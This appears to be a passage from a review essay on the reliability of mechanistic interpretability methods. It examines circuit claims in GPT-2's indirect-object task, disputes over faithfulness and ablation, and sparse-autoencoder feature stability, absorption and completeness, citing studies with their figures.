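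The zeros for their own explanation were also useful, because they led Wu and colleagues to inspect the networks behind them. Many did not fit the explanation. In some, neurons were missing for certain pairs of vectors. In others, a quantity that should have been the same throughout the circuit varied. Excluding these networks left 55 of the 100, with an average guarantee of 91.7 per cent. Every network they examined had the properties reported in the two earlier papers, so they noticed the difference only because the proofs failed.

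Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network where they knew the coset explanation could not hold, and the results pointed in the same direction as before. The interventions could have refuted the coset explanation, but results consistent with it were only weak support.

Researchers therefore settled the dispute mainly by finding structure in the weights that both groups had overlooked and proving how it related to their descriptions. The compact proofs then showed how many networks the combined explanation covered. Although the networks had only one hidden layer, this took about twenty months from the first paper and left nearly half of them only partly explained. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) cites the episode as a reason to develop audit guidelines for the field.

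### Sparser networks and thresholds set in advance

Researchers can make such disputes less likely by training networks that are easier to read. In 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which most weights are zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. They found small, readable circuits for simple tasks in Python code, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, and tested them by ablation. These networks learned from real code, so they are more realistic than models trained on arithmetic. But a sparse network is less capable than an ordinary one of similar size, and its circuits may not exist in ordinary networks.

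Another proposal is to decide what would count as success before looking at the results. McCann, an independent researcher, did this for a two-layer transformer with about 104,000 parameters, which reads strings of brackets and keeps track of how deeply they are nested. An explanation had to meet four thresholds:

1. Its predictions had to differ from the network's by less than 0.0001 on a standard measure (the Kullback–Leibler divergence).
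2. Its weights had to match the network's, with a mean squared error below 0.001.
3. Its predictions of what happens when someone alters a single component had to correlate with the measured effects at above 0.99.
4. Its predictions of the loss after removing a component had to meet the same standard.

The outcome was less impressive than the list suggests. McCann's explanation was a cleaned-up copy of the trained network, so its weights matched automatically. The original method for predicting the effects of interventions did badly, with correlations between −0.63 and 0.59 across five networks. McCann replaced it with one that is mathematically guaranteed to give almost exactly the measured effect, and the correlations rose above 0.9995. Only the first threshold was therefore a real test within a single network, and the result overshot it by a factor of 1.74. When McCann applied one network's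 explanation to others trained separately on the same task, the correlations were only between 0.52 and 0.69.

McCann reports all of this openly, and fixed thresholds make it harder to redefine a failure as a success. But they offer little protection if researchers can replace the measurement after it gives a bad result. It would be safer to fix the measurement along with the threshold, and to confirm beforehand that a wrong explanation could fail the test.

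The failures led McCann to a new hypothesis, that separately trained copies of a network hold much the same information in rotated coordinates. McCann tested it on nine copies of Pythia-70m, a language model with about 70 million parameters. A sparse autoencoder trained on one copy reconstructed another copy's activations worse than a constant average would have. After a single rotation, it did almost as well as on the copy it was trained on. This is evidence about how the copies correspond to one another, but not much evidence about how any of them produces its answers.

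### What does not carry over to large models

Running every input is the first check to become infeasible as problems get larger. Gross and colleagues used sequences of four numbers because that was the longest length at which they could still check every case. Without the exact figure from that check, they could not have measured how much accuracy their shorter proofs gave up.

All three teams also knew from group theory which structures to look for, and nobody has a comparable theory of how to write an essay or answer a medical question. Stander and colleagues found the work difficult even though they list several advantages over anyone studying a real-world model: a small network, access to every input and a task that mathematicians had studied in depth.

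Compact proofs also have trouble showing that small errors don't build up, even in a one-layer network. The network's attention scores come from multiplying four matrices, each close to a simple pattern with small errors. In practice the errors mostly don't build up, but Gross and colleagues had no short argument for why, so their proof had to assume the worst possible combination. The resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. Larger models have many more layers through which such errors could compound. Gross and colleagues suggest estimating what typically happens instead, but that would give up the certainty that makes a proof attractive.

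Even a proof that scaled would cover only properties that someone can define exactly. "Outputs the largest number" is easy to define, and so is accuracy on a fixed list of questions. Nobody has an equally exact definition of honesty, or of having no intention to mislead users.

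## Claims about circuits in language models

Researchers who look for circuits in a language model have to do without most of the checks that work in toy models with known answers. They usually choose one narrow behaviour, find a subset of components that reproduces it, and test the subset by ablation. Such work can lead to three different claims:

1. The circuit is enough to preserve the behaviour on the tested prompts.
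2. The circuit is the mechanism by which the model produces the behaviour.
3. The same mechanism operates on other inputs and in other models.

The usual tests mainly support the claim that the circuit is enough to produce the behavior, and even that result depends on how the researchers ablated the model.

### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) described a circuit in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, that has since become a standard test case. In the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues generated prompts like this from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. On 100,000 of them, the model gave a higher probability to the right name than to the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time.

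Their circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which are components that move information from one position in the text to another. Leaving out some supporting heads, it works as follows:

1. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice and pass on the position of its first appearance.
2. Other heads use this information to turn the attention of later heads away from "John".
3. The later heads, called name movers, attend to the remaining name and copy it into the output.

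Wang and colleagues also calculated what each name mover head would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the head's five highest-rated outputs more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. This is evidence about how the circuit works, as well as evidence that it is enough to perform the task.

Another experiment showed that ablation can make important heads look unimportant. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers at once, the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over the copying. They added eight of these "backup" heads to the circuit.

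The circuit also leaves out GPT-2's layers of ordinary neurons, which sit between its attention layers and make up a large part of the model. Wang and colleagues left these layers running in all their main experiments. The model could do the task with almost any one of them knocked out, but it failed when all except the first were knocked out. The claim that 26 heads are enough therefore applies to a model with its neuron layers still in place.

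### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for a good circuit, all based on one measurement. A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. For each prompt, they subtracted the wrong name's logit from the right name's. *F*(*C*) is the average difference when the circuit *C* runs normally and every other head is fixed at its average activation on similar sentences with three unrelated names. For the whole model *M*, *F*(*M*) was 3.56.

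**Faithfulness** requires the circuit to perform about as well as the model, so |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| must be small. The gap was 0.46, meaning the circuit kept 87 per cent of the model's average preference for the right name.

**Completeness** requires the circuit and the model to remain similar after both lose the same heads. For every subset *K* of the circuit, |*F*(*C* ∖ *K*) − *F*(*M* ∖ *K*)| should be small, where *C* ∖ *K* is the circuit without *K*. The criterion is meant to catch duplicate circuits that a researcher has missed. If a model contains two identical circuits and either can do the task, a researcher who finds only one will still measure perfect faithfulness. Removing that circuit's heads from both *C* and *M* reveals the omission, because the model can still do the task and the emptied circuit can't.

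Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test only some of them. Random subsets and whole groups of similar heads produced small gaps. A search that built up a subset one head at a time, to make the gap as large as possible, reached 3.09, or 87 per cent of the model's original preference. Completeness requires the gap to be small for every subset, so this result was enough to refute it.

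**Minimality** requires every component *v* to matter in at least some situation, meaning that |*F*(*C* ∖ (*K* ∪ {*v*})) − *F*(*C* ∖ *K*)| is large for some subset *K*. Every head changed the result by at least 1 per cent of the original preference for some choice of *K*. This shows that every head has some effect, but 1 per cent is a low threshold, and Wang and colleagues could choose the most favourable *K* they found for each head.

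A smaller circuit, without the backup heads and the heads that push against the right answer, had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, so it matched the model better than the full circuit did. But removing components at random easily showed that it was incomplete. Ranking the two circuits by faithfulness alone would therefore have favored the less complete one.

### How the ablation changes the result

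The 87 per cent figure comes from one way of running the test. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same method. They then repeated the test on the indirect-object circuit with several variations.

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections between heads, but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated connections, at the positions in the sentence that the circuit specifies, the median score was well above 100 per cent, meaning that the circuit gave the right name a larger lead over the wrong one than the whole model did. Miller and colleagues consider this version of the test the closest match to the original hypothesis. Other versions gave scores below zero, meaning that the circuit ranked the wrong name above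 the right one.

The score also depended on the order of the arithmetic. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging the percentages gave a substantially higher score than averaging the logit differences first. The percentages for single prompts varied widely, and a few were in the tens of thousands. The circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. They illustrate this with a tiny network, compiled from a known program, that computes the proportion of characters so far that are the letter *x*. One of its connections carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Replacing the connection's activity with activity from another input changes nothing, so the connection looks unnecessary, but setting it to zero removes the positions and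 makes it look essential. Whether the connection belongs in the circuit depends on whether working out the positions counts as part of the task.

The same applies to GPT-2. An average over similar sentences preserves the information that a name should come next, so the indirect-object circuit explains how the model selects which name to write, but not how it determines that a name should come next. The claim that a circuit is enough is therefore incomplete until the researcher specifies the ablation. Once that is clear, the claim can be quite checkable. In the compiled networks, three automatic methods recovered the known circuit perfectly when they used the same kind of ablation as the reference answer.

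Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the criteria into formal statistical tests. Three of the tests were deliberately strict:

- On a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to score higher.
- Once the circuit is gone, the performance of the remaining components should be statistically unrelated to that of the full model.
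- Removing any connection in the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. For comparison, Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit and removed connections from those.

Two circuits compiled from known programs passed all three tests. Of four circuits that researchers had found in trained networks, one passed two tests and another passed one. The other two, the indirect-object circuit and another circuit in GPT-2 small, failed all three. Removing about 20 per cent of the indirect-object circuit's connections had little effect. This is compatible with the earlier minimality result, because that result was about whole heads and the researchers could choose the comparison.

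The circuit did much better against random circuits, and was significantly more faithful than those 90 per cent as large as the whole model. Wang and colleagues had clearly found something real, but the strict tests don't support the stronger claim that they had isolated the whole mechanism and nothing else.

Shi and colleagues also found a reason to distrust tests that only knock a circuit out. When they did this by substituting activity from a similar sentence, knocking out the entire model did less damage than knocking out the indirect-object circuit alone. The effect disappeared when they set the activity to zero instead. The size of the damage evidently depends on the replacement values as well as the importance of the circuit.

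### Many circuits that are all enough

Even if a circuit passed every faithfulness test perfectly, many other circuits might do the same. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* tested this on a network small enough that every possible circuit could be tried. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

In that network, 85 circuits each performed the task perfectly on their own. They had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each in terms of logic gates such as AND and OR, for a total of 45,543 explanations. The paper also reports a search in the opposite direction, which started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that behave like their intermediate steps, even when someone swaps in values from another input. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, in a total of 159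 ways. Perfect results from interventions (the second of Pearl's causal levels) therefore did not single out one algorithm.

The problem grew with the size of the network. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, but only up to about four functions. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

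These networks are all tiny compared with a language model, and training on varied text may rule out many alternatives. The paper acknowledges the difference but argues that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scale should show why. Choosing the simplest circuit does not solve the problem, because several circuits can be equally simple, and one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a completely different algorithm.

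A pragmatic reply is that an explanation need not be unique if it lets people predict and control the behaviour. This is reasonable for an engineer who wants to change which name GPT-2 writes, since any circuit that allows the change is enough. It is less reassuring for someone who disables a circuit and concludes that the model can no longer produce the behaviour. That conclusion can be wrong because other components may take over, as the backup heads in GPT-2 do.

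### Would two analysts report the same thing?

In practice, the settings researchers choose determine which of the many possible circuits they find. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much those settings affect what an analyst would report. The motivation was the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document the general logic of those systems. A circuit is useful evidence for this only if a second competent analyst would report something compatible.

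Mahale used GPT-2 small, the indirect-object task and one software library, and varied seven choices. Every option came from a published implementation.

| Choice | Number of options |
|---|---|
| Objective used to find the circuit | 7 |
| What replaces the ablated activity | 7 |
| Which altered prompts the replacement comes from | 4 (for five of the seven replacements) |
| Metric used to evaluate the circuit | 4 |
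| Threshold that determines the circuit's size | 3 |
| Version of the prompts | 2 |
| Sample of prompts | 5 |

These choices allow 18,480 combinations. One of the seven objectives crashed whenever Mahale ran it, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of those, no circuit met the threshold. The remaining 7,561 each produced a circuit.

A fixed computer program then reduced each circuit to one of nine possible statements, which combined the layers the behaviour mainly depended on (early, middle or late) with whether the circuit was "sparse", "moderate" or "distributed". If *n*ᵢ of the *N* analyses produced statement *i*, the share of pairs of analyses that disagreed is 1 − Σ*n*ᵢ(*n*ᵢ − 1) / *N*(*N* − 1), which came to 73.2 per cent. The most common statement, produced by 41.1 per cent of the analyses, described a distributed circuit in early layers. The next, produced by 28.5 per cent, described a sparse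 circuit in late layers.

The choice of metric had the largest effect, but 59.4 per cent of pairs still disagreed when both analyses used the same metric, so agreeing on one setting would not have removed the disagreement. The median pair of circuits shared only 4 per cent of their connections.

Mahale gave every combination equal weight, whereas researchers tend to use a few familiar ones. The 73 per cent figure therefore does not measure how many published circuits are wrong or how often two research groups would disagree. The discarded analyses were also spread unevenly across the metrics, so one of the four accounts for 52 per cent of the analyses that remained.

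A more serious weakness is that many of the circuits were poor. About a third had only ten of the model's 32,491 connections. Accuracy rose with circuit size, from 51 per cent to 95 per cent, and guessing between the two names would achieve about 51 per cent. A careful analyst would probably reject a circuit that does no better than guessing. Much of the disagreement therefore involves at least one circuit that does not preserve the behaviour. Mahale provides strong evidence that the software's output depends on its settings, but much weaker evidence about how often good circuits conflict. The study also covers only one model and one task, and a planned replication on a second model had not yet been run.

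Mahale considers another objection. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits with different components can carry out the same computation, so the conflicting statements might all describe one mechanism. But the circuits did not generally succeed on the same prompts. Pairs agreed on about 60 per cent of prompts, hardly more than their accuracy alone would produce by chance. Circuits that were guessing would also give this result, but the match was just as weak among the larger, more accurate circuits. These made few errors, however, which left less to compare.

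### Whether coarser claims are more stable

In Mahale's data, analysts disagreed about the broad picture as well as the details. When the statement mentioned only early, middle or late layers, 57.3 per cent of pairs still disagreed. The figure was 39.5 per cent for a different statement, which was written for people affected by a system's decisions and had only two possible versions.

These rates are lower partly because there are fewer ways to disagree. With nine equally common statements, 89 per cent of pairs would differ, compared with 67 per cent for three and 50 per cent for two. The observed rates are 82, 86 and 79 per cent of those maximums, so making the statement coarser hardly reduced disagreement relative to the maximum.

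The result most favourable to the reply comes from comparing only circuits of the same size and considering only the layers. Disagreement then fell to 27.1 per cent, compared with 38.2 per cent for random circuits. But the 27.1 per cent figure includes 2,692 analyses with circuits of 5,000 or 10,000 connections, which all produced the same statement. Random circuits that large also produce a single statement, so this agreement is uninformative. Without these analyses, Mahale's figures imply that about 45 per cent of same-size pairs disagreed.

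All of these statements are about a circuit's location or size, or about which part of the prompt matters. A claim about *how* the model does the task might be more stable. Two analysts could disagree about the layers and still agree that GPT-2 finds the repeated name and copies the other one. Mahale's program never described the algorithm, so the study cannot show whether analysts would agree on it.

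Wang and colleagues tested their algorithm's prediction that a model relying on repetition should make more errors when the right name is repeated too. They added a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", between the trip to the store and John's gift. The model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent on ordinary prompts. When the extra sentence repeated the wrong name instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent, so the added length did not cause the errors.

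This is good evidence that repetition matters, although Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of such prompts without knowing the circuit. However, an algorithm that discards every repeated name would have no name left to write, and the model still preferred the correct name in more than three-quarters of cases. The model must be using something outside the published account on these prompts, even though they differ from the originals by only one sentence.

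### The same circuit in another model

Wang and colleagues briefly examined the next larger version, GPT-2 medium. A small set of heads again directly affected the choice of name, but some of them did not attend to the names, so the larger model may do the task in a more complicated way.

The result of comparing circuits between models also depends on how researchers measure similarity. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained models with about 416 million parameters to choose the next step in short logical proofs. They compared an ordinary model with one in which training had kept 75 per cent of the weights at zero. They listed the ten attention heads with the most connections in each model's circuit, then measured similarity by dividing the number of heads on both lists by the number on at least one.

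On prompts that both models solved, the overlap was 0.67, but this is weak evidence of a shared circuit because it depended on how the software settled ties. Many heads had tied scores, and the software took them in numerical order, so it tended to pick heads with the same numbers in both models. When Sheng and Fu settled the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.03. Groups of connections overlapped by 0.16, about the same as a random baseline.

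However, a low overlap does not show that the models work differently. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that a head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so two models could carry out the same computation with differently numbered heads. Trott distinguishes five ways two circuits might correspond: they may do the same job, form at the same stage of training, sit at a similar depth, interact with other components in the same way, or occupy a similar region of the space of possible weights.

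Trott tested two of these, timing and depth, on heads that attend to the previous token. The tests used four sizes of Pythia model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine separately trained copies of each. In all four sizes, the heads typically appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens. Their development over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between copies of the same size and 0.95 between different sizes. Their depth was less predictable. In the smallest models, they formed in the third layer in some copies and the fourth in others.

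Some coarse claims therefore carry over between models, at least for a very simple kind of head. But Trott measured only where the heads attended and didn't test whether they affected the models' predictions. Knowing when a head forms is also little help in working out how a model uses it.

Sheng and Fu ranked three training conditions by the size of the resulting circuits, and the ranking stayed the same when they extracted the circuits again or represented the attention heads differently. They warn that a reproducible ranking does not show that they had extracted the same components each time.

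The most relevant support for coarse claims about mechanisms comes from work by Tigges and colleagues, cited by Trott and by Sheng and Fu. It found that algorithms and types of component can persist through training and across model sizes, even when the heads that implement them change. Anyone who wants to apply the GPT-2 account to another model would therefore have to look for heads that perform the same functions, wherever they are, and repeat the interventions there.

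## Claims about features: from one named feature to all of them

A circuit made of attention heads leaves open which concepts those heads pass around, so many researchers start from features instead. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), and the claims they base on it range from modest to sweeping. Take deception as an example:

1. A particular entry in the SAE's dictionary becomes active on text about deception.
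2. Changing that entry's activity changes what the model writes.
3. The entry is one of the units that the model itself uses.
4. The dictionary has an entry for every feature of the model.
5. The model has no feature for deception.

Researchers can directly test what an entry in a feature dictionary responds to and what happens when they change it. They have only indirect evidence on whether the entry is one of the model's own units, and almost no way to confirm that a dictionary is complete or that a feature is absent.

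### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

A layer whose activations have *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but many more if the directions may overlap slightly. According to the superposition hypothesis, models use such overlapping directions to represent more features than they have dimensions. The overlaps cause little interference as long as only a few features are active at a time. The hypothesis would also explain why single neurons respond to unrelated concepts, since each neuron contributes to many directions.

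Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the hypothesis as **x** = *a*₁**f**₁ + *a*₂**f**₂ + … + *a*ₘ**f**ₘ. Here **x** is the layer's activation, **f**ⱼ is the direction of feature *j*, and *a*ⱼ is how strongly the feature is active. The number of features, *m*, is much larger than *n*, and almost all the *a*ⱼ are zero for any given input. Researchers can observe only **x** and want to recover everything on the right-hand side.

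An SAE attempts this in two steps. Its encoder turns **x** into a long list of activities, **z**, one for each dictionary entry. Its decoder then multiplies each activity by that entry's direction and adds up the results to get a reconstruction, **x̂**. Training adjusts both steps to minimise the average of

‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ‖**z**‖₁

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction, so it penalises losing information. The second adds up the activities of all the entries, so it penalises using many entries at once. Without this second term, a dictionary with more entries than dimensions could copy every activation perfectly using directions that mean nothing. The number λ sets the weight of the second term, and a higher λ leads to fewer active entries and a larger error. Some newer types, called TopK SAEs, have no such penalty and instead keep only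 the *k* largest activities for each input.

Neither term rewards the SAE for matching the model's own features. Researchers hope the sparsest good reconstruction will be the right one. Whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct is the error, which *From What to How* (2025) writes as ε(**x**) = **x** − **x̂**.

### Does the entry respond to its concept?

Precision is the share of an entry's activations that fall on the concept, and recall is the share of the concept's occurrences that activate the entry. Reading the passages that activate an entry most strongly gives some idea of its precision but none of its recall, because those passages don't include the occurrences it misses.

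Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) measured both in *A is for Absorption*, using a concept with an undisputed right answer, the first letter of a word. They studied Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, and a public collection of SAEs trained on it. One entry seemed to detect words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1, was 0.81. But it was inactive on "short", although the model could spell the word and a simple probe could read its first letter from the same activations. An entry for the word "short" was active instead.

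Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, and a small calculation shows why training encourages it. Suppose that "short" activates two features, "starts with S" and "short", each with strength 1 and at right angles to the other. A dictionary with one entry for each feature must activate both entries, for a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. If the "short" entry instead points halfway between the two features, it can produce the same reconstruction alone with activity √2, for a penalty of about 1.41. The error is zero in both cases, so training favours the second dictionary, whose "starts with S" entry doesn't activate on "short". The same reduction in penalty is possible whenever a specific feature always occurs together with a more general one.

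An ablation confirmed that the "short" entry had taken over the missing information. Removing that entry reduced the model's preference for the answer "S" far more than removing any other entry did. After Chanin and colleagues took the "starts with S" direction out of the "short" entry, removing the rest of it had no significant effect. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the main entry is completely inactive and one other entry clearly dominates.

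Feature splitting is a milder problem than absorption. One dictionary had separate entries for capital L and lowercase l, which are easy to add back together. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into commas, full stops and question marks, with no entry left for punctuation in general. Absorption is harder to repair because the exceptions are scattered among entries that appear to be about something else.

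The first-letter test works because a computer can list every word that starts with S. No such list is possible for deceptive passages, so the recall of a "deception" entry is unknown even if its precision looks excellent. Automatic descriptions do not solve this problem. For each of a range of datasets, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) took the entry that best predicted the labels and had a language model describe it. Some descriptions were wrong, and some entries had no apparent connection with the subject of the dataset whose labels they predicted.

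### Does changing the entry change behaviour?

Researchers can answer this by raising or lowering the entry's activity, as Templeton and colleagues did with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, but only for the prompts they try. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that the effect of such steering varies widely across inputs, and that on some it fails or has unintended consequences. In one case the paper cites, a refusal feature found in chat-formatted text did not carry over to ordinary web text in the same model.

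A successful edit is also weaker evidence about the model's units than it seems. Korznikov and colleagues tested edits by exchanging dictionary activities between two words, such as "Paris" and "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still answer that people there speak French. Fully trained dictionaries scored about 0.72. Dictionaries whose directions had to stay close to their random starting points scored 0.73, and those with completely random, fixed directions scored between 0.57 and 0.62. This may be partly because the test uses training to select which activities to exchange. With tens of thousands of entries available, it may find a combination that works even if no single entry matches anything in the model.

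### Are the entries the model's own units?

If a dictionary's entries are units that the model uses, a second SAE trained on the same model should find them again. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust across two random seeds, the numbers that determine an SAE's starting weights. But *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found much less agreement with larger dictionaries and the newer TopK type of SAE.

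Paulo and Belrose paired the entries of two dictionaries to make the pairs as similar as possible. A pair counted as the same feature if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder directions (1 means the same direction, 0 means right angles). Two dictionaries of about 131,000 entries for Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, shared only 30 per cent of their entries. Two dictionaries of about 33,000 entries for the much smaller Pythia-160m shared 42 per cent. When they trained nine dictionaries on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the entries in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these entries had clear descriptions, so an entry can be easy to interpret and still depend on the random seed used in training.

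Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with a dictionary of 16,384 entries. About 52 per cent of entries reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, while about 10 per cent reappeared in no more than 5 per cent of them. On average, an entry reappeared in about three-quarters of the other runs. Entries reappeared much more often than in Paulo and Belrose's study, but the two results are hard to compare because the models and dictionary sizes differ and Gerasimov and colleagues matched only the decoder directions. More training helped up to a point, but about 8 per cent of entries were still unstable after ten billion tokens.

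The unstable entries mostly responded to surface patterns such as word fragments. The word "substring" occurred in 39 per cent of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11 per cent for stable entries. Deleting unstable entries barely affected the reconstruction, even when Gerasimov and colleagues deleted four times as many of them to make up for their being active less often.

Unstable entries may still correspond to something in the model. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions to see how the instability can arise. Eighty features pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 all lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly from every seed, but entries for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The runs tended to find the plane but divide it up differently. Unstable entries in GPT-2 were similarly concentrated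 in a region with fewer dimensions, which recurred from run to run even though the entries did not. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that all instability has this cause. Where it does, another team can reproduce the claim that the model uses a particular region, but not the claim that it uses a particular direction within that region.

Two runs of the same method can produce the same error, so reproducibility is not proof either. The original type of SAE, trained with the penalty described above, was the most stable that Gerasimov and colleagues tried, with fewer than 1 per cent of its entries unstable. But it reconstructed less of the activations than TopK SAEs did at a similar level of sparsity.

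#### Controls with random networks

Another way to test the method is to apply it to networks that have learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. They had a language model describe a sample of entries and measured how well the descriptions predicted where each entry was active. In many settings, especially with the larger models, random and trained networks had similar scores.

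Text already has a sparse structure, because any particular word is absent from most sentences, and a random network can pass that structure on. An SAE trained on such a network may therefore have an entry that really does respond to the word "the". But when Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated an entry, they found that entries in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in the random ones stayed tied to one or a few. They conclude only that a high average description score is not enough to show that an SAE has found something the model learned, not that SAEs fail on trained models.

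Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the control with GPT-2 and also measured stability across seeds. In the random network, the share of stable entries fell sharply, but many descriptions still scored highly. Stability is therefore a more informative check than a good description, at least for telling a trained network from a random one.

Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the SAE instead of the model. In one version they fixed the decoder's directions at random values and trained the rest. In another they fixed the encoder instead. In a third they let the decoder's directions move, but kept their cosine similarity to the random starting point at 0.8 or above. This third version came close to a fully trained SAE on most measures. It scored 0.87 against 0.90 for the quality of descriptions, and 0.79 against 0.85 for reconstruction.

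Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current metrics cannot show that an SAE has learned meaningful features, and they present this as a criticism of the metrics rather than of SAEs. The conclusion is fair, but the third version is not really random, because a cosine similarity of 0.8 allows each direction to turn by about 37 degrees, which leaves considerable room for learning. The versions with a fully fixed part scored only 0.58 and 0.60 for reconstruction, so that measure does detect some learning. The results are more damaging for tests of whether a single entry can pick out a concept, such as the topic of a news story, because a dictionary of completely random directions did as well as a trained one in some settings.

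### Does the dictionary contain every feature?

One missing concept is enough to refute this claim, and researchers found many missing from the dictionaries Anthropic published in 2024. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of them in their largest dictionary. This check works only for concepts that someone thinks to look up, so a dictionary with a feature for every borough might still lack thousands of features that nobody has a name for.

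It is also unclear what a complete dictionary would have to contain, because there is no agreed rule for counting features. Punctuation could count as one general feature, as three specific ones, or as all four. Researchers have also disagreed about dense entries, which are active on more than 10 per cent of tokens and sometimes on more than half. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) argues that these entries reflect something real in the model, though it describes the question as open until then. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating a dictionary as a useful way of dividing up the activations, not as an exhaustive list of what the model uses.

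#### What the reconstruction error can hide

The usual substitute for a count is explained variance, which is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared reconstruction error to the total variance of the activations, so a score of 1 means perfect reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues' main SAEs scored 0.89, leaving 11 per cent of the variance unexplained.

A high score is little reassurance, because the missing 11 per cent of the variance could contain anything, including features that matter a great deal for safety. A rare feature also contributes so little variance that leaving it out hardly changes the score. If 64 features of similar strength are active on a typical token, a feature of that strength that is active on only one token in 10,000 accounts for roughly 1/64 × 1/10,000 of the variance, or one part in 640,000. A dictionary without it would still score 0.89. If a model rarely behaved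 deceptively, a feature specific to that behaviour could be this rare.

Korznikov and colleagues showed how large the effect can be by generating artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave four types of SAE the right number of entries and level of sparsity, which nobody could do for a real model.

| Type of SAE | Explained variance | True features recovered |
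|---|---|---|
| TopK | about 71% | 43% |
| Three other leading types | about 71% | 7–9% |

These figures come from a version in which some features were much more common than others, as in real models. The SAEs recovered almost only the most common ones. Dictionaries with the same score differed about fivefold in coverage, which could be seen only because the true features were known. In an easier version, with all features equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them, so the approach can work under favourable conditions. The artificial features occurred independently of one another in these tests. Korznikov and colleagues expect the dependence between real features to make recovery harder.

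#### Counting the features that nobody has found

Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many fish live in a lake without catching them all. They catch some, mark them, put them back and fish again. If 30 per cent of the second catch carries marks, the first catch was probably about 30 per cent of the population. Disagreement between seeds makes it tempting to apply the same method to features.

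Suppose two dictionaries list 1,000 features each and have 300 in common. The first contains 30 per cent of the features in the second, so perhaps it contains 30 per cent of all features. The estimated total is then 1,000 × 1,000 ÷ 300, or about 3,333. Together the dictionaries list 1,700 different features, which would leave about 1,633 undiscovered.

The estimate depends on assumptions that hold reasonably well for some fish but not for features. The same overlap of 300 fits very different totals:

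| What might be true of the model and the dictionaries | Expected overlap | True total |
|---|---|---|
| Every feature is equally easy to find | 300 | about 3,333 |
| Every dictionary finds the 250 common features, plus a random 750 of the 11,250 rare ones | 250 + 50 | 11,500 |
| Both dictionaries find all 300 features that exist, and their other 700 entries are artefacts of training | 300 | 300 |

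The assumption that all features are equally easy to find is the most clearly false. In the artificial data, SAEs found the common features and missed the rare ones. In Pythia, the entries that were active least often tended to have no match in other dictionaries, although there were exceptions. When some features are much harder to find than others, the formula underestimates the total.

The two searches must also be independent. Paulo and Belrose's SAEs were trained on the same data in the same order with the same objective, so they are likely to miss some of the same features. If two dictionaries listed the same 1,000 features, the formula would give a total of exactly 1,000, however many features both had missed.

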